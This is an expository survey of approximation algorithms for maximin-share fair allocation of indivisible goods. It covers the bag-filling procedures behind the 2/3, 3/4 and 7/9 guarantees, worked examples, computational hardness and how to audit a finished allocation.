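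Later procedures with higher targets have to protect the invariant or find a substitute. Heidari and colleagues describe two ways to protect it. One is to start bags with valuable goods, so that these are never the last ones added. The other is to favour the agents most likely to have trouble later when several accept a bag, whereas the proofs above let any of them take it. Huang and Zhou use a substitute, because at 7/9 a bundle given away may be worth too much to a waiting agent. They track k imaginary bundles for each waiting agent, some of which may be worth less than 1, and show that the remaining goods are at least as valuable to her, rank by rank, as those in the imaginary bundles.

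### Where the argument breaks above 2/3

At a general target α, the reductions {1} and {k, k + 1} leave goods worth less than α, and less than α/2 after rank k. A completed bag can therefore be worth almost

$$\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{2}=\frac{3\alpha}{2}$$

to a waiting agent. This is at most 1 only if α ≤ 2/3. At α = 3/4 the bound is 9/8, so each bag may take an eighth of a unit too much.

A few agents can absorb the excess. Suppose again that the stock runs out after s bags. The goods left are worth at least k − 3αs/2 to a waiting agent, but less than α(k − s), since she rejects every remaining bag. These two bounds contradict each other whenever k − 3αs/2 ≥ α(k − s). The hardest case is s = k − 1, when only one agent is left, and it gives the condition

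$$\alpha\le\frac{2k}{3k-1}.$$

The procedure therefore guarantees 4/5 for two agents, 3/4 for three and 8/11 ≈ 0.727 for four, and the ratio falls towards 2/3 as the number of agents grows. Barman and Krishnamurthy had reached the same ratio in 2017 with a greedy algorithm, but *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* describes their analysis as involved.

The procedure itself can fail above this ratio, even when all agents are identical. Let four agents each value eight goods at 4 and twelve goods at 1. Each agent's share is 11, the value of two goods worth 4 and three worth 1. At α = 3/4 the target is 8.25, and the fourth and fifth goods are worth 8 together, so neither reduction applies. Each bag starts with a good worth 4. If the procedure adds four of the small goods, the bag is worth 8 and nobody accepts it. If it then adds another good worth 4, the bag is worth 12, one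 more than a full share. Three such bags leave the last agent only two goods worth 4 each, which give her 8/11 of her share, below the target.

The three-good reduction {2k − 1, 2k, 2k + 1} would have helped here, because the goods ranked seventh, eighth and ninth are worth 9 together. At α = 3/4, it also limits every good after rank 2k to less than 1/4, which is small enough to be the last good in a bag. But the goods ranked k + 1 to 2k can still be worth almost 3/8 each, so they have to go into the bags early too.

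Garg and colleagues considered starting each bag with either two of the larger goods or one. With two, some agent may value the pair alone at more than 1. Garg and Taki, who start their bags with pairs, can bound a pair's value only by 3/4 + 3/8 = 9/8. With one, the small goods may run out and leave only goods that are too valuable to add last. Splitting the larger goods into finer classes produced many special cases with no simple rule to cover them, and Garg and colleagues concluded that their approach seemed unable to guarantee more than 2/3.

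## Reaching 3/4, and why progress stopped there

To raise the guarantee to 3/4, bag filling has to start each bag with two goods instead of one. Suppose k agents remain and none of them values {1}, {k, k + 1} or {2k − 1, 2k, 2k + 1} at 3/4 or more. Then each good after rank 2k, called a small good, is worth less than 1/4 to every remaining agent and is safe to add last. The best 2k goods go into the bags first, two to a bag, but such a pair can be worth nearly 9/8, so the one-unit invariant can fail before any small goods are added.

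For example, let four agents each value two goods at 42, six at 20 and eighteen at 2. Each agent's share is 60, because she can make two bundles of one 42 and nine 2s, and two bundles of three 20s. The target is 45, and no reduction applies. If we pair the eight most valuable goods, best with worst, second best with second worst, and so on, the bags are worth 62, 62, 40 and 40. After two agents take the bags worth 62, the remaining goods are worth 116, less than the 120 that the invariant requires for two waiting agents. This does no harm here, because three small goods raise each of the other bags to 46. A proof of the 3/4 guarantee has to show that the low-value bags always make up for the high-value ones.

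### Matching agents to large goods

Ghodsi and colleagues gave the first proof of a 3/4 guarantee in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*. Most earlier methods were inherently limited to 2/3, and many researchers had concluded that no better guarantee was possible. The new procedure first gives out large goods one at a time, to agents who will still need more, and then fills bags.

The procedure first matches some agents with one good each, which they value at 1/2 or more. It chooses this first group so that every agent outside it values each of the group's goods at less than 1/2. Each member now has a good worth between 1/2 and 3/4 to her, so she needs at most another 1/4. The procedure then gives out single goods that would complete a member's bundle. It forms a second group from the other agents in a similar way and puts the rest in a third. After this, each unsatisfied agent values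 at most one remaining good at 1/4 or more, and no single remaining good would complete the bundle of an unsatisfied member of the first two groups.

Bag filling can now begin, but when several agents accept a bag, it matters who gets it. An agent envies another if she would rather have the other's large good. The procedure picks a matching with the greatest total value among those with the most pairs, which rules out cycles of envy. If agents 1 and 2 each preferred the other's good, swapping the goods would increase the total, and the same is true of longer cycles. The members of a group can therefore form a line in which nobody envies anyone ahead of her. If the procedure serves them in that order, an agent who leaves takes a large good that the agents behind her value no more than their own.

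The proof also needs a reduction for pairs. If one agent values a pair of goods at 3/4 or more, and no other agent values the pair at more than 1, then giving her the pair is a valid reduction. Consider any other agent's MMS partition. If both goods are in one bundle, that agent gives up the bundle. If they are in two, that agent merges the bundles, which are worth at least 2 together, so at least 1 remains after the pair is removed.

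The hardest part of the long full analysis is proving that everyone in the second group has received a bundle by the end, which requires counting edges in a graph on that group's goods.

### The Garg–Taki procedure

Garg and Taki replaced the matchings with one more greedy reduction, {1, 2k + 1}, the best good and the best small good. The procedure tries it only when no agent accepts {1} or {2k − 1, 2k, 2k + 1}. Every agent then values good 1 at less than 3/4 and good 2k + 1 at less than 1/4, so no agent values the pair at more than 1, and the argument for pairs applies.

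With the normalization that *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* added, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Order the instance and apply the four reductions at 3/4, testing all of them again after each success, until none applies. Let k be the number of agents who remain.
2. Normalize their values, so that each agent has an MMS partition into k bundles worth exactly 1, and order the goods again.
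3. Set up k bags, $B_j=\{j,\ 2k+1-j\}$ for j = 1, …, k. The small goods form the stock.
4. If a waiting agent values some bag at 3/4 or more, give it to her, and repeat this step as long as possible.
5. If agents are still waiting, add one small good to any remaining bag and go back to step 4.

Leftover goods can go to anyone. With four agents, the starting bags are {1, 8}, {2, 7}, {3, 6} and {4, 5}, as in the example above. Garg and Taki also give a strongly polynomial version, which does not need the shares' values.

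The procedure fails only if the stock runs out while some agent a is still waiting. The proof that this never happens has two cases, depending on how a values the starting bags.

### When no starting bag is worth more than 1

Suppose a values every starting bag at 1 or less. A bag that received no small goods is still worth at most 1 to her. A bag that did receive some was worth less than 3/4 before the last one, which added less than 1/4, so it is also worth less than 1. If the stock runs out while she waits, she values at least one remaining bag at less than 3/4. All k bags together are then worth less than

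$$(k-1)+\tfrac34=k-\tfrac14$$

to her. But the bags now contain all the goods, which are worth exactly k to her, so this is impossible.

### When some starting bags are worth more than 1

Call a bag heavy if a values its two starting goods at more than 1, and light if she values them at less than 3/4. Now suppose there is at least one heavy bag. When another agent takes a heavy bag, that agent removes more than an even share of the value, as a measures it. The proof shows that a must then value the small goods highly enough that they do not run out.

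The first step is to bound the value of a heavy bag. Let {j, 2k + 1 − j} be a heavy bag. Any of the best j goods, together with any other of the best 2k + 1 − j goods, is worth more than 1, so two such goods cannot share a bundle of her normalized MMS partition. The best j goods therefore lie in j different bundles, and the goods ranked j + 1 to 2k + 1 − j lie in the other k − j bundles. There are 2(k − j) + 1 of these goods, so some bundle contains three of them. The least valuable of the three is worth at most 1/3, so good 2k + 1 − j, which is worth no more, is also worth at most 1/3. The better good in the heavy bag is therefore worth more than 2/3. Since no good is worth 3/4 or more, a heavy bag is worth less than 3/4 + 1/3 = 13/12.

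Good 1 is worth more than 2/3 to agent a, and she rejected the pair {1, 2k + 1}, so every small good is worth less than 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12 to her. A light bag therefore ends up worth less than 3/4 + 1/12 = 5/6, which saves at least 1/6 of a unit.

It remains to compare the excess in the heavy bags with the savings in the light ones. A simple count of heavy bags is too crude, so the proof measures the excess with a shift. Write the starting bags in a row and match the better good of each bag with the worse good of the bag ℓ places earlier. Let ℓ be the smallest shift for which all these new pairs are worth at most 1:

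$$v_a(j)+v_a(2k+1-j+\ell)\le 1\quad\text{for } j=\ell+1,\dots,k.$$

ℓ is at least 1 because a heavy bag exists. In the example, ℓ = 2 because shifting by one place still pairs a 42 with a 20, while shifting by two places leaves only pairs of 20s.

Let H be the number of heavy bags and L the number of light ones. If H is larger than ℓ, we can pair the better good of each heavy bag after the first ℓ with the worse good of the heavy bag ℓ places earlier. Each of these H − ℓ pairs is worth at most 1. That leaves ℓ better goods, each worth less than 3/4, and ℓ worse goods, each worth at most 1/3, so the heavy bags are worth less than H + ℓ/12 in total. If H is at most ℓ, the same bound holds because each bag is worth less than 13/12.

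Bags that are neither heavy nor light start between 3/4 and 1, and a would accept them as they are, so they never receive small goods while she waits. Adding up all the bags at the moment the stock runs out gives

$$k<\Big(H+\frac{\ell}{12}\Big)+\frac56L+(k-H-L),\qquad\text{so}\qquad L<\frac{\ell}{2}.$$

Failure is thus possible only if there are few light bags. But few light bags need few small goods, and a large shift means that the small goods are valuable. Since a shift of ℓ − 1 was not enough, there is a rank j, at least ℓ, with

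$$v_a(j)+v_a(2k-j+\ell)>1.$$

As before, the best j goods lie in j different bundles of her MMS partition, and none of these bundles contains another of the best 2k − j + ℓ goods. Only the remaining j − ℓ of the best 2k goods could join them, so at least ℓ of these bundles contain just one of the best 2k goods. That good is worth less than 3/4, so small goods must contribute more than 1/4 to each such bundle, and more than ℓ/4 in total.

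The light bags can't absorb that much. Each of them starts above 1/2. To see this, take the first heavy bag in the row. Its better good is worth more than 2/3, so every earlier bag already contains a good worth that much. Its worse good is worth more than 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and every later bag contains two goods at least as valuable. A light bag therefore takes in less than 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3 in small goods. If the stock has run out, all the small goods are in light bags, and

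$$\frac{\ell}{4}<\text{value of the small goods}<\frac{L}{3}<\frac{\ell}{6},$$

which is a contradiction. Every agent therefore receives at least 3/4 of her share.

Garg and Taki's original proof follows the same plan with weaker bounds. Without normalization, they could show only that the better good in a heavy bag is worth more than 5/8, that the bag is worth less than 9/8, and that small goods are worth less than 1/8. They also had to rearrange the agent's MMS partition until no bundle contained two goods worth more than 5/8 each. A normalized instance needs no rearranging, because two such goods would be worth more than a whole bundle.

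### Slightly more than 3/4

At a target of 3/4 + δ, the reduction {1, 2k + 1} can lower the remaining agents' maximin shares. One of these agents may value the removed pair at almost 4/3 of the target, or 1 + 4δ/3. If she merges the two bundles that lost a good, the combined bundle may be worth little more than 1 − 4δ/3, which is below her original share of 1.

Garg and Taki repaired this with dummy goods. Whenever the reduction takes more than 1 in value from an agent, the procedure adds a fictional good worth the excess to her, so that her share, counted with the dummy, stays at least as high as before. Nobody receives a dummy good, and the procedure discards them all before it fills any bags. Garg and Taki used slack in their original count to show that the value lost with the dummies still permits δ = 1/(12n).

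The simplified proof affords more, and the case without heavy bags shows where the new formula comes from. Let n be the original number of agents and d the number of dummy goods, so that d + k ≤ n. The appendix to *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* bounds each dummy good by 4δ/3 and each filled bag by 1 + 4δ/3. If agent a is waiting when the stock runs out, then

$$k<\frac{4\delta}{3}\,d+\Big(\frac34+\delta\Big)+(k-1)\Big(1+\frac{4\delta}{3}\Big).$$

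Rearranging gives 1/4 < δ(4(d + k) − 1)/3, and since d + k ≤ n, this is impossible when δ ≤ 3/(16n − 4). In other words, the last agent accepts a bag about a quarter of a unit short of her full share, and the procedure can spread that quarter over everyone else. The case with heavy bags adds the condition δ ≤ 1/36. Together they give the guarantee

$$\frac34+\min\Big\{\frac1{36},\ \frac{3}{16n-4}\Big\}.$$

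The two terms are equal at n = 7, so the formula gives 7/9 for up to seven agents. It gives 0.774 for eight agents and falls towards 3/4 as the number of agents grows.

Most agents can be guaranteed considerably more than the minimum. Akrami, Garg and colleagues, in *Improving Approximation Guarantees for Maximin Share* (2024), rank the n agents by priority and guarantee the agent at rank i at least the larger of 3/4 + 1/(12n) and 2n/(2n + i − 1) of her share. With ten agents, the first gets her full share, the fifth gets at least 0.833 of hers, and only the last three are guaranteed just the minimum of 0.758. If the order is random, every agent gets at least 0.825 of her share in expectation.

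### An instance on which the method gets stuck

Both improvements shrink as n grows, and a family of instances shows that this procedure can't avoid it. There are n agents with identical values and 3n − 1 goods. With four agents, the goods are worth

$$7,\ 7,\ 6,\ 6,\ 5,\ 5,\ 4,\ 4,\ 4,\ 4,\ 4.$$

Each agent's share is 14, from a partition into bundles with values {7, 7}, {6, 4, 4}, {6, 4, 4} and {5, 5, 4}. With the goods numbered from most to least valuable, the starting bags {1, 8}, {2, 7}, {3, 6} and {4, 5} are each worth 11. If the target is above 11, each of the four bags needs another good, but only three goods remain. The reduction bundles {1}, {4, 5}, {7, 8, 9} and {1, 9} are worth 7, 11, 12 and 11, so an agent who leaves through a reduction gets at most 12. Whatever the target, the procedure either fails or gives some agent at most 12/14 of her share.

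In general, the best 2n goods have the values 2n − 1, 2n − 1, 2n − 2, 2n − 2, …, n, n, the other n − 1 goods are worth n each, and the share is 4n − 2. Every starting bag is worth 3n − 1, and the most valuable reduction is worth 3n. The procedure therefore can't guarantee more than

$$\frac{3n}{4n-2}=\frac34+\frac{3}{8n-4}.$$

| Agents | Guarantee of the 2023 analysis | Most the procedure can guarantee |
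|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7778 | 0.8571 |
| 10 | 0.7692 | 0.7895 |
| 100 | 0.7519 | 0.7538 |
| 1,000 | 0.7502 | 0.7504 |

When n is large, a better analysis could at most roughly double the small term above 3/4, and no analysis could turn it into a constant.

Better allocations exist for this instance, since identical agents can each take one bundle from their common MMS partition. That partition puts the two best goods together, which the reductions and starting bags never do. The example therefore limits procedures that use these reductions and bags, but doesn't affect the upper bound for the problem itself. It predates the maximin share. The full version of *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* notes that Deuermeyer, Friesen and Langston found it in 1982, when they studied how to schedule jobs so that the first machine to finish does so as late as possible.

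### A constant above 3/4 for every number of agents

Akrami and Garg got past this instance by changing both parts of the procedure. First, they dropped the dummy goods used with the reduction {1, 2k + 1}, because with many agents these goods could add up to too much value. Without them, the remaining agents' shares can fall, but Akrami and Garg showed that when the reductions run at the target 3/4 + ε, no remaining agent's share drops below 1 − 4ε, however many reductions there are.

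The idea is that an agent can regroup the damaged bundles of her MMS partition. Each use of the reduction removes a large good worth less than 3/4 + ε and a small one worth less than 1/4 + ε/3. In one of the worst cases, three reductions have damaged four bundles: three bundles have lost a large good each, and the fourth has lost three small goods. She needs to make only one bundle out of what is left, and it is worth more than

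$$3\Big(\frac14-\varepsilon\Big)+\Big(\frac14-\varepsilon\Big)=1-4\varepsilon.$$

To make up for the loss, the rest of the procedure must reach 3/4 + δ after normalization to the lower share, where δ = 4ε/(1 − 4ε). This δ is about four times the final improvement over 3/4.

The second change deals with the agents for whom the old proof fails. Such an agent values every starting bag at 1 or less and good 2k + 1 at 1/4 − 5δ or more. A filled bag can then be worth up to 1 + 4δ/3 to her, and over many bags the excess adds up to more than the last quarter unit can cover. All the agents in the tight instance are of this kind. The old arguments still work for all other agents. If an agent has no heavy bag and values good 2k + 1 at less than 1/4 − 5δ, filled bags stay below 1 in her valuation. If she has a heavy bag, the comparison of heavy and light bags still works for δ up to 0.011.

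Akrami and Garg use δ = 3/956, and what happens next depends on whether more than 59/60 of the remaining agents are blocking agents. If not, the procedure stays almost the same, except that a blocking agent has priority whenever several agents accept a bag. Let b be the number of blocking agents, and suppose one of them is waiting when the stock runs out. Any bag that went to a non-blocking agent must be worth less than 3/4 + δ to her, or she would have had priority. All the goods together are then worth less than

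$$b\Big(1+\frac{4\delta}{3}\Big)+(k-b)\Big(\frac34+\delta\Big)$$

to her. This is at most k as long as b is at most 59k/60, but the goods are worth k to her, so she can't be left waiting.

If more than 59/60 of the agents are blocking agents, the priority goes to the few others, and the procedure changes more. It first gives away every two-good starting bag that somebody accepts. It then uses a new reduction, {1, 2}, which gives the two best goods to an agent who accepts them, and repeats it until nobody does. After applying the reductions with three and four goods again, it recounts the remaining agents as k and starts new bags with three goods each:

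$$C_j=\{j,\ 2k+1-j,\ 2k+j\}.$$

Finally, it fills these bags from the remaining goods.

Giving away the two best goods can ruin another agent's share, but blocking agents are safe from this because they value the small goods so highly. Before the new reduction begins, nobody accepts any remaining two-good bag. The bag with the best good contains another good worth at least 1/4 − 5δ to a blocking agent, so the best good is worth less than

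$$\Big(\frac34+\delta\Big)-\Big(\frac14-5\delta\Big)=\frac12+6\delta$$

to her. If two of her bundles have each lost one such good, she can merge them and still have at least 1 − 12δ. Her share never falls below that level, however often the procedure uses {1, 2}.

The four-agent version of the tight instance shows why this helps. After one agent takes {7, 7}, the remaining goods are worth 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4. They form the bags {6, 4, 4}, {6, 4, 4} and {5, 5, 4} for the other three agents, so everyone gets exactly 14. With so few agents and such a low target, the two-good bags would have been given away anyway, and the new steps matter only in larger versions. Akrami and Garg write that giving away the two best goods seems to be the only way to beat 3/4 by a constant on this family.

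The few non-blocking agents are easy to satisfy. A bag that goes to a blocking agent is worth less than 3/4 + δ to any non-blocking agent still waiting, because she had priority. A bag that goes to another non-blocking agent may be worth up to 3/2 + 2δ to her, but fewer than one in sixty bags go to non-blocking agents.

For the blocking agents, the three-good bags leave only goods after rank 3k to add, and each of these is worth less than 3/16 + δ/4. A filled bag is then worth less than 15/16 + 5δ/4, which is below the reduced share of 1 − 12δ. As before, some bags may be worth more than the share from the start, and a second comparison of supply and demand deals with them. Its tightest condition is

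$$\frac78-\Big(38+\frac56\Big)\delta\ \ge\ \frac34+\delta,$$

which holds for δ up to 3/956. Converting back to the original shares gives ε = 3/3836, or about 0.0008.

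## Running a procedure when the shares are unknown

Most of the procedures above begin by scaling each agent's maximin share to 1, which requires knowing the share. The share is usually unknown, and computing it can take far longer than allocating the goods. A procedure can instead use an estimate slightly below the share, which weakens the guarantee a little. Or it can start from a target that is too high and lower it whenever a run proves it unreachable, which takes more time.

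### Why a share is hard to compute

The partition problem asks whether a list of positive whole numbers adding up to 2T can be split into two groups that each add up to T. To restate this in terms of shares, take two agents and, for each number, one good that both agents value at that number. When the goods are split into two bundles, the less valuable bundle is worth at most T, and it is worth exactly T only if the numbers split evenly. So each agent's maximin share is T if such a split exists and less than T otherwise. For example, the numbers 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9 give a share of 15, from {6, 9} and {2, 5, 8}. The numbers 3, 3, 8, 8 and 8 also add up to 30, but they give a share of only 14, from {8, 8} and {3, 3, 8}.

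A polynomial-time method for computing shares would therefore solve the partition problem, which is NP-complete, so no such method exists unless P = NP. The same holds for any larger number of agents n, because we can add n − 2 goods worth T each.

With two agents, the difficulty comes from values with many digits. If an agent spreads 1,000 points over fifty goods, a computer can list every total that some bundle reaches in about 50,000 steps by adding the goods one at a time. When the number of agents is unrestricted, finding a full-share allocation is strongly NP-hard, which means that it stays hard even when the values are small whole numbers. Haris Aziz and colleagues proved that this holds even if all agents are identical, as Gupta and Seetharaman (2026) recount in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is $\Delta_2^P$-complete*.

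Proving that a share is high is easier than proving that it is low. A partition whose bundles are all worth at least 14 proves that the share is at least 14. In general, there is no comparably short proof that every partition has a bundle worth less than 15.

### Estimating the shares from below

Finding an agent's MMS partition is the scheduling problem that Deuermeyer, Friesen and Langston studied, with goods as jobs and bundles as identical machines. *A polynomial-time approximation scheme for maximizing the minimum machine completion time* (Woeginger, 1997) gave the first approximation scheme for this problem. For any fixed ε > 0, the scheme finds a partition whose least valuable bundle is worth at least 1 − ε times the agent's share. With m goods and n agents, it takes $O(c_\varepsilon\, m\log n)$ time, where $c_\varepsilon$ depends only on ε.

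*Approximation Schemes for Scheduling on Parallel Machines*, a later paper by Alon, Azar and colleagues, shows where the constant comes from. Let L be the average value of a bundle. The scheme gives any good worth L or more its own bundle, then recomputes the average for the rest. It rounds goods worth more than L/λ to multiples of L/λ², where λ is a whole number that grows with the desired precision, and replaces the smaller goods with packages worth L/λ each. This leaves at most about λ² different values. Since bundles worth 2L or more are unnecessary, each bundle holds at most 2λ items. An integer program then chooses how many bundles of each kind to use, and the original goods replace the rounded ones.

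The running time is linear in the number of goods, but the constant grows exponentially in 1/ε. With the constants in the proof, ε = 0.05 requires λ = 300, and the bound on the number of kinds of bundle, $\lambda^{4\lambda}$, has nearly 3,000 digits. Because the problem is strongly NP-hard, no scheme can also run in time polynomial in 1/ε unless P = NP. Garg and Taki therefore consider approximation schemes of little practical use when ε is small.

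In theory, though, these schemes turn many existence results into algorithms. Suppose a procedure runs in polynomial time and gives every agent α times her share when it knows the shares. We run it with estimates $s_i$ that satisfy

$$(1-\varepsilon')\,\mathrm{MMS}_i\le s_i\le \mathrm{MMS}_i .$$

Agent $i$ can still divide the goods into $n$ bundles worth at least $s_i$ each, so the proof works with $s_i$ in place of her share. She receives at least $\alpha(1-\varepsilon')\mathrm{MMS}_i$, which equals $(\alpha-\varepsilon)\mathrm{MMS}_i$ when $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/\alpha$.

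Some procedures lose precision twice. The algorithm of Amanatidis and colleagues first estimates the shares and later has agents divide the remaining goods approximately, so its guarantee is about (2/3)(1 − ε′)². Setting ε′ = 3ε/4 keeps this above 2/3 − ε. The earlier algorithm of Kurokawa and colleagues keeps the full 2/3 because its bound without approximation error is slightly higher, which leaves room for the error. But this margin shrinks like 1/n, so the estimates have to become more precise as n grows, and the running time is no longer polynomial in n.

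### Starting from the proportional share

An agent's proportional share takes one sum and one division to compute, and it is never below her maximin share. A procedure that gives each agent at least α times her proportional share therefore also gives her at least α times her maximin share. However, this target may be impossible to meet, as when two heirs divide a single painting and one of them gets nothing.

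This risk doesn't arise when a proof uses only the total value of the goods. In the 1/2 algorithm of Amanatidis and colleagues, an agent who values a single good at half her current average or more takes it and leaves. The others recompute their averages, and once nobody else can leave, they take turns picking their favourite remaining good. This gives each of them at least her average minus the value of her favourite good, which is by then less than half her average. Every agent therefore gets at least half her maximin share, and nobody has to compute the shares.

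For a 3/4 guarantee, knowing each agent's total value for the goods is no longer enough to run the procedure. The reduction {1, 2k + 1}, which gives away the best good and the best small good when k agents remain, is safe only if the agents who stay can reach their targets. Garg and Taki therefore start from the hypothesis that each agent's maximin share equals the proportional share, and test it.

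1. Scale each agent's values so that her proportional share is 1, and apply the reductions with one, two and three consecutive goods at 3/4. These are final, because they lower nobody's share, whatever it is.
2. When none of them applies, allow {1, 2k + 1} as well, but treat this and all later reductions as tentative.
3. Set up the two-good bags. For each agent who values some bag at more than 1, count the light bags, those worth less than 3/4 to her. Call their number L, and let x be the total value they lack to reach 3/4. Check whether she values the small goods at x + L/8 or more.
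4. If everyone passes, make the tentative reductions final and fill the bags. If someone fails, undo the tentative reductions, lower her target and repeat.

The amount x + L/8 is enough because each small good is worth less than 1/8 to such an agent, so no light bag exceeds 3/4 by more than 1/8. The proof of the 3/4 guarantee shows that an agent whose true share is 1 always passes the test, so if an agent fails, her target is too high.

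Her new target is the highest level at which she would accept one of the three safe reductions, accept another large-and-small pair, or pass the test. She would fail again at any level between the new target and the old one, so her share can't lie there.

If an agent can accept a safe reduction at her new target, she leaves permanently. The other kinds of update can recur for an agent only after certain updates to others, which limits the total number of updates to $O(n^3)$. The algorithm takes $O(n^5m)$ steps on an ordered instance, or $O(nm(n^4+\log m))$ including sorting. For ten agents and fifty goods, $n^5m$ is five million.

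### The search for 7/9 targets

Huang and Zhou update targets without relying on the details of the bags. Their allocation procedure tests bundles in a fixed order, first short ones and then bags that it fills good by good. An agent with target $t_i$ accepts a bundle T if $v_i(T)\ge \tfrac79 t_i$. The search starts with every target at the proportional share and records each bundle that an agent rejects, even if somebody else takes it. If the run leaves agents unserved, each of them gets the new target

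$$b_i=\max\Big\{\tfrac97\,v_i(T): T\text{ was tested and } v_i(T)<\tfrac79 t_i\Big\},$$

and the procedure starts again with all the goods. In other words, an unserved agent lowers her demand just enough to accept the best bundle she rejected.

The new target is never below her true share. The proof uses two facts:

- As Huang and Zhou prove, the procedure always serves an agent whose target is at most her share, whatever targets the others have.
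- Targets matter only in the comparisons between $v_i(T)$ and $\tfrac79t_i$. If every comparison has the same result, the procedure tests and gives away the same bundles, since fixed rules settle all ties.

Suppose a run leaves agent i unserved. By the first fact, $t_i>\mathrm{MMS}_i$. If $b_i<\mathrm{MMS}_i$, consider a second run with her target lowered to $\mathrm{MMS}_i$ and all other targets unchanged. She still rejects every bundle she rejected before, because each was worth at most $\tfrac79b_i$, which is less than $\tfrac79\mathrm{MMS}_i$. She still accepts every bundle she accepted before, because her target is lower. By the second fact, the two runs are identical, so she is again unserved, which contradicts the first fact. Therefore $b_i\ge\mathrm{MMS}_i$.

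The argument compares each agent's new target with the old targets of the others, so the search can update all unserved agents at once. When a run serves everyone, each agent has at least 7/9 of her target, which is no lower than her maximin share. The proof does not require the search to start at the proportional share, so it can start at a tighter upper bound instead.

The original version of the paper, from late 2025, reached only 7/9 − ε in polynomial time. The language model GPT-6.1 Pro later proposed the construction for the full 7/9, and Huang and Zhou checked it.

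### An example with four runs

Suppose three agents all value four goods at 21, 6, 5 and 4. Their maximin share is 6, from the partition {21}, {6} and {5, 4}, but their proportional share is 12. In the first run, each agent therefore demands 7/9 of 12, or about 9.33. Agent 1 takes the good worth 21. Both remaining agents then reject {5, 4} because it is worth only 9. The next bundle in the fixed order that either of them accepts is {6, 4}, worth 10. Agent 2 takes it, and agent 3 rejects the last good, worth 5.

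The best bundle that agent 3 rejected was {5, 4}, so her new target is 9 · 9/7 ≈ 11.57 and she now accepts bundles worth 9. The search continues as follows, with agent 1 taking the 21 each time.

| Run | Agent 2 demands | Agent 3 demands | Agent 2 receives | Agent 3 receives | Best bundle the unserved agent rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.33 | 9.33 | {6, 4} | nothing | {5, 4}, worth 9 |
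| 2 | 9.33 | 9 | nothing | {5, 4} | {5, 4}, worth 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | {5, 4} | nothing | {6}, worth 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | {5, 4} | {6} | none unserved |

Agent 3's final target is 6 · 9/7 ≈ 7.71, still above her share of 6. In this case she gets her full share, although she is guaranteed only 7/9 of it.

### What the running time means in practice

Every update lowers an agent's target, but an agent could in principle have as many possible targets as there are bundles, and the number of bundles is exponential. Huang and Zhou bound the number of updates by counting the bundles that the procedure can test. Before the procedure first fills a bag, it tests only bundles of at most four goods, mostly from limited positions in the common order. These bundles give $O(n^3m^2)$ possible targets over all agents, and each agent can reach each of her targets only once. Between such updates, every run begins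 bag filling with the same agents and goods, and $O(n^2m^2)$ further updates are possible. Multiplying the two bounds gives $O(n^5m^4)$ runs. Each run takes $O(n^2m)$ steps, so the whole search takes $O(n^7m^5)$ steps.

For ten agents and fifty goods, $n^7m^5$ is about 3 × 10¹⁵, compared with five million for the 3/4 algorithm's $n^5m$. These are worst-case bounds without their constant factors, so they don't predict the running time on an ordinary instance. In the example, $n^5m^4$ is 62,208, but the search needed only four runs. A single run takes little computation, so the search is worth trying even when its worst-case bound looks impractical.

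The first fact alone is enough for a simpler search, which lowers an agent's target by 1% whenever a run leaves her unserved. Her target falls only while it is above her share, so it never drops below 99% of the share, and she ends up with at least 0.99 · 7/9 = 0.77 of it. If ten agents each spread 1,000 points over fifty goods in whole numbers, their targets start at 100 and every positive share is at least 1. After setting aside anyone whose share is zero, the search needs fewer than 4,600 runs, or roughly 23 million steps before constant factors. This method isn't strongly polynomial, because the number of runs depends on the size of the values, but for many users its simplicity would justify losing less than one percentage point of the guarantee.

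### Auditing a finished allocation

Verifying a claimed ratio α for an allocation requires checking that $v_i(A_i)\ge\alpha\,\mathrm{MMS}_i$ for every agent $i$. An upper bound on $\mathrm{MMS}_i$ is often enough. The proportional share is one such bound, so the inequality holds for any agent whose bundle is worth at least α times her proportional share.

If she doesn't pass, a tighter bound may settle the matter. Remove her r most valuable goods, where r is less than n. They lie in at most r bundles of her MMS partition, so at least n − r bundles remain untouched, each worth at least her share. Therefore

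$$\mathrm{MMS}_i\le \frac{\text{her value for all goods except her best } r}{n-r}.$$

In the four-run example, agent 3 received a good worth 6. Her proportional share is 12, and with α = 7/9 the first test requires about 9.33, so it is inconclusive. The three goods other than the best one are worth 15 in total, so her maximin share is at most 15/2 = 7.5. She passes because 7/9 of 7.5 is about 5.83, which is less than 6.

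A partition can show that the claim is false. A quick way to find a good one is to go through the goods from most to least valuable, adding each to the bundle worth least so far. Alon and colleagues cite a proof that the least valuable bundle is then worth at least 3/4 of the share. If that bundle is worth s, the share lies between s and 4s/3. An agent who received goods worth less than αs has therefore received too little, and one who received goods worth 4αs/3 or more passes.

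Only the cases in between need an exact calculation, and for full shares it can be as hard as the partition problem. Gupta and Seetharaman prove this with three agents, two of whom value nothing. In one instance of their construction, agent 1 holds a good worth 29 to her, and the other goods are worth 1, 4, 10, 12, 16 and 18. She could make three bundles worth 30 each, namely {29, 1}, {12, 18} and {4, 10, 16}, so 29 is one short of her share. If the last five values are 6, 6, 16, 16 and 16 instead, no such partition exists and 29 is enough. Her proportional share is 30 in both cases, so the quick test doesn't distinguish them at α = 1. At α = 7/9 she needs at most 23.33 and passes immediately.

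Even in the hard cases, the auditor can check the claim for an agent without computing her exact share, by searching for a division of the goods into n bundles that she values at more than $v_i(A_i)/\alpha$ each. Finding one disproves the claim for her, and an exhaustive search that finds none proves it.

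## Dividing, matching and exchanging bundles

Bag filling assigns each bundle before starting the next. Two older methods build many bundles at once and determine afterwards who gets which. In one, an agent divides the goods into bundles and a matching assigns them. In the other, agents collect goods in parallel and swap bundles when they envy each other. Both methods guarantee each agent slightly more than 2/3 of their maximin share.

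### One agent divides

Steinhaus described the dividing method for three people sharing a cake, and Kuhn extended it to any number. *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division* (Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi, 2019) gives a general form that also covers indivisible goods. Each agent has a target value and accepts any bundle worth at least that much to them. While k agents are waiting for a bundle, a round runs as follows.

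1. One waiting agent, the divider, divides the remaining goods into k bundles that she accepts.
2. Every other waiting agent says which of these bundles she accepts.
3. A matching gives some agents one accepted bundle each, chosen so that no unmatched agent accepts a matched bundle. The matched agents leave.
4. If anyone is still waiting, the next round starts with the goods that are left.

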